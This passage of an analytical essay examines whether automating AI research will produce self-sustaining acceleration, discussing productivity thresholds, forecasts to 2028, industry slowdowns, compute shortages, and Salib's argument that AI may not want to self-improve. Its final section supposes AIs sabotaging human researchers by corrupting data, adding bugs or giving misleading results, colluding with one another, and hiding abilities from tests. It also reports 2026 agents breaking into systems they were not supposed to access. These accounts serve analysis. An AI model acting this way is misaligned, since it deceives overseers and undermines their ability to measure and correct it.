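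The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

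The 9% is probably too high. The paper describes the fourfold estimate as very likely an exaggeration, and research effort also depends on computing power for experiments. In one estimate the paper cites, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' work counts for a third of research effort, making every researcher four times as productive raises that effort by only 59%, or about 3% a point.

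The threshold is much less certain than it looks, though, because it changes a lot with the assumed growth rates, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% |

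The Epoch AI author who reviewed the estimates gives a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency as a best guess. With that gain and threefold growth in research effort, the threshold falls below the generous 9% but stays above the 3%. Effort may be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many coding models, which would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak is therefore reasonable, but it depends on uncertain estimates.

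It is also an average over the period when AI was becoming useful, and the effect of each extra point is probably rising. Anthropic's staff claimed that the newest internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had. If that were true and research effort rose in proportion, the newer model would meet the 15% threshold as long as it scored less than 4.5 points above the older one. If researchers' work counted for only a third of research effort, the difference would have to be less than 1.5 points. METR distrusted this kind of self-report in May, so the claim can't settle the question, but it shows how quickly the answer could change.

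Even self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could keep getting better at making AI software more efficient without improving much at anything else, because tasks with quick automatic checks suit it best. That would make it even more likely that self-programming comes before everyday competence. The authors think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though they note that a narrow system might discover a better way for AI to learn, which would help with everything.

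It might also be short. Some parts of training can be sped up only to a fixed limit. A calculation that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, for instance, can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI might quickly run out of improvements like this, and its progress might then slow unless it had also started to improve the harder parts, such as the basic design of the models.

The intermediate period could end before or after AI reaches the threshold of doing all AI research. An AI could do all of the research and still fail to accelerate it if discoveries got harder fast enough. Progress could also start to accelerate by itself while people still did some of the work. Weak feedback is a reason to expect the last steps to take longer, but it doesn't indicate how many steps there are.

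### What researchers and companies expect by 2028

Alan Chan, Sören Mindermann and their co-authors reach a similar conclusion about the present in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also from September. They think the gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

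Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, they expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. They say AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, of AI research within a few years. They cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Their argument about the consequences starts with the size of the workforce. If AI could match the best researchers at about today's running costs, the computers that one leading company already has could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. These companies now employ thousands of people. More efficient software would increase the number of AI researchers further. At the current pace of improvement, it would grow 100-fold in about four years if efficiency is tripling annually, or in two years if it is rising tenfold annually. The number of researchers in the United States took seven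 decades to grow that much.

According to the paper, the evidence on what could hold this back, such as harder discoveries and scarce computing power, is mixed or indirect. It also reports that the amount of text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Practice on problems with checkable answers can make up for the shortfall in programming and much of AI research, but less easily in biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment.

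The companies' own targets are similar. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That date falls between Kokotajlo's and METR's dates for automated research, and before Jack Clark's deadline of the end of 2028. Companies have an interest in sounding close to this goal, but their dates and outsiders' dates now differ by less than they used to. thezvi argues that naively extrapolating METR's result would bring the date forward to 2027. Like most such extrapolations, this assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

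### Slowing down on purpose

People might also decide to wait. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems they weren't supposed to access. Afterward, OpenAI paused some of its training and withheld a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic paused part of its work.

These steps affect the intermediate period differently. Withholding a model reduces the company's revenue and leaves outsiders uninformed about it, but barely delays self-programming AI, because the company can still use the model for research. Anthropic's unreleased models are an example, since the acceleration is clearest when METR includes them.

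A pause in training delays progress, though often by less than the length of the pause, because researchers can keep developing methods in the meantime and use them all in the next model. A pause in using AI for research can also cause a delay shorter than the pause itself. Suppose a company's best models have been doubling its pace of research, and it stops using them for this work for six months. Its researchers still make six months of progress at the pace they would have without the models. Once the models are back, the company needs three months to reach the point it would have reached by the end of the six months if it had kept using them.

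On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious request in an essay, urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

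Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. If AI has doubled the pace of research, returning to the old pace would make each remaining year of work take two, so companies would have to stay at that pace for two years to gain one, and for four years to gain two. That is a long time to keep such an agreement when any company that broke it would progress twice as fast as the others.

METR's study covered the weeks on either side of the essay and found Anthropic going faster than ever. This isn't good evidence for or against a charge of hypocrisy, because models that finished training in September or October resulted from earlier decisions, and Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, which one company can't do alone. McCandlish said METR's work began well before Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators as part of "pacing the frontier", but thought the work showed why they were needed.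 An agreement to limit the pace would be hard to enforce if nobody outside the companies could measure it.

A slowdown aimed at AI research might even create a period that would otherwise never occur, in which AI is broadly capable but still needs human researchers to improve it. If everyday competence includes physical tasks, AI that can program itself currently looks likely to arrive before AI with that competence. But if companies deliberately held back the automation of AI research for several years while others went on improving household robots, broadly capable robots could arrive first.

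### Chips, electricity and neighbours

Shortages could have the same effect without any agreement. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and wider economic growth among the things that could slow it. Money is the most basic limit, because spending that began at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year would exceed that output in just over four years.

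Opposition from local residents led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. Companies can often build elsewhere, so the capacity lost is probably less than the capacity cancelled.

A moderate shortage would cause only a moderate delay. If growth in computing capacity fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the world would take 2.6 years to reach the capacity it would otherwise have reached in two. The delay would be about seven months, or less if better software made up some of the difference.

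A shortage of chips also forces companies to choose how to use them. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. AI systems that do research now need some of the same chips. If chips are scarce, a company with a million of these systems might be unable to run experiments for most of them, so the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would be much less productive than its size suggests.

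By October, there was little sign that a shortage of chips had become the main constraint on progress at Anthropic. METR found that progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute, the opposite of what such a constraint would produce. Chips could quickly become the main constraint, though, because a company tends to use up the easiest ways to save compute first.

### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

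All these forecasts assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Peter Salib, a law professor, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. He says that words like "fear" and "want" can be read as metaphors. His argument requires only a system that pursues goals and acts as if it had reasons.

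His example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector starts taking apart the computers the paper clip maker runs on, because they contain steel. The first AI has failed at alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match its maker's.

An AI can't solve this by copying its own goal into its successor if that goal is to maximise the paper clips that *it* makes. The copy will try to maximise its own production and become a stronger competitor for the same metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does and not for what happens in the world.

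Giving an AI and its successor the same goal doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI may not have learned the goal its designers had in mind. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to value keys for their own sake. Similarly, training that rewards paper clips might produce one AI that values bending wire and a successor that values casting metal. The successor would make more paper clips but would fail by the first AI's standards.

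Whether an AI would hold back then depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise this danger, and align its successors.

| Order of arrival | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement, recognising the danger, alignment | It improves itself at first, then stops until it can align a successor |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising the danger | It improves itself without stopping |
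| Recognising the danger first, then the other two in either order | It waits until it has both of the others |
| Alignment first, then the other two in either order | It improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib thinks recognising that advanced AI might be dangerous is easier than improving AI, and that alignment is harder than both. Most people can follow the argument for the danger, only a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

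Salib's argument depends mostly on that condition. In 2026 people decide what AI research to do, and AI helps because companies have trained it to do what users ask. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level without its cooperation, and he excludes AI that works as a tool from his argument. Most of the speed-up that METR measured came from AI working as an assistant. If a model declined to help build its successor, its developer would probably treat this as a fault and retrain it.

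An AI might also not care about its own survival. If it valued good answers for users, whoever produced them, it would have no reason to object to a successor that gave better ones. It would still have to worry that the successor might turn out to have different goals, so this possibility weakens Salib's argument but doesn't refute it.

Even if he is right, the plateau he describes doesn't straightforwardly lengthen the intermediate period. Self-programming AI is defined by what it can do, so the period would already be over if an AI could improve itself but declined to, even though the intelligence explosion would be delayed.

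Reluctance could lengthen the period only if it appeared while AI was still doing part of the research and people the rest. This is possible in Salib's ordering, in which an AI would recognise the danger before it could do all the work. He suggests that AIs might agree to hold back human researchers too, by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. The AIs might cooperate more easily than people do, since there could be few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code.

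A model that was holding back would be very hard to distinguish from one that lacked the skill. When GPT-6 can't finish a debugging task, a lack of skill is by far the more likely explanation, and faster progress at Anthropic suggests that its models aren't holding much back. But if a model did hold back, tests could underestimate its abilities and make self-programming AI seem further away than it is.
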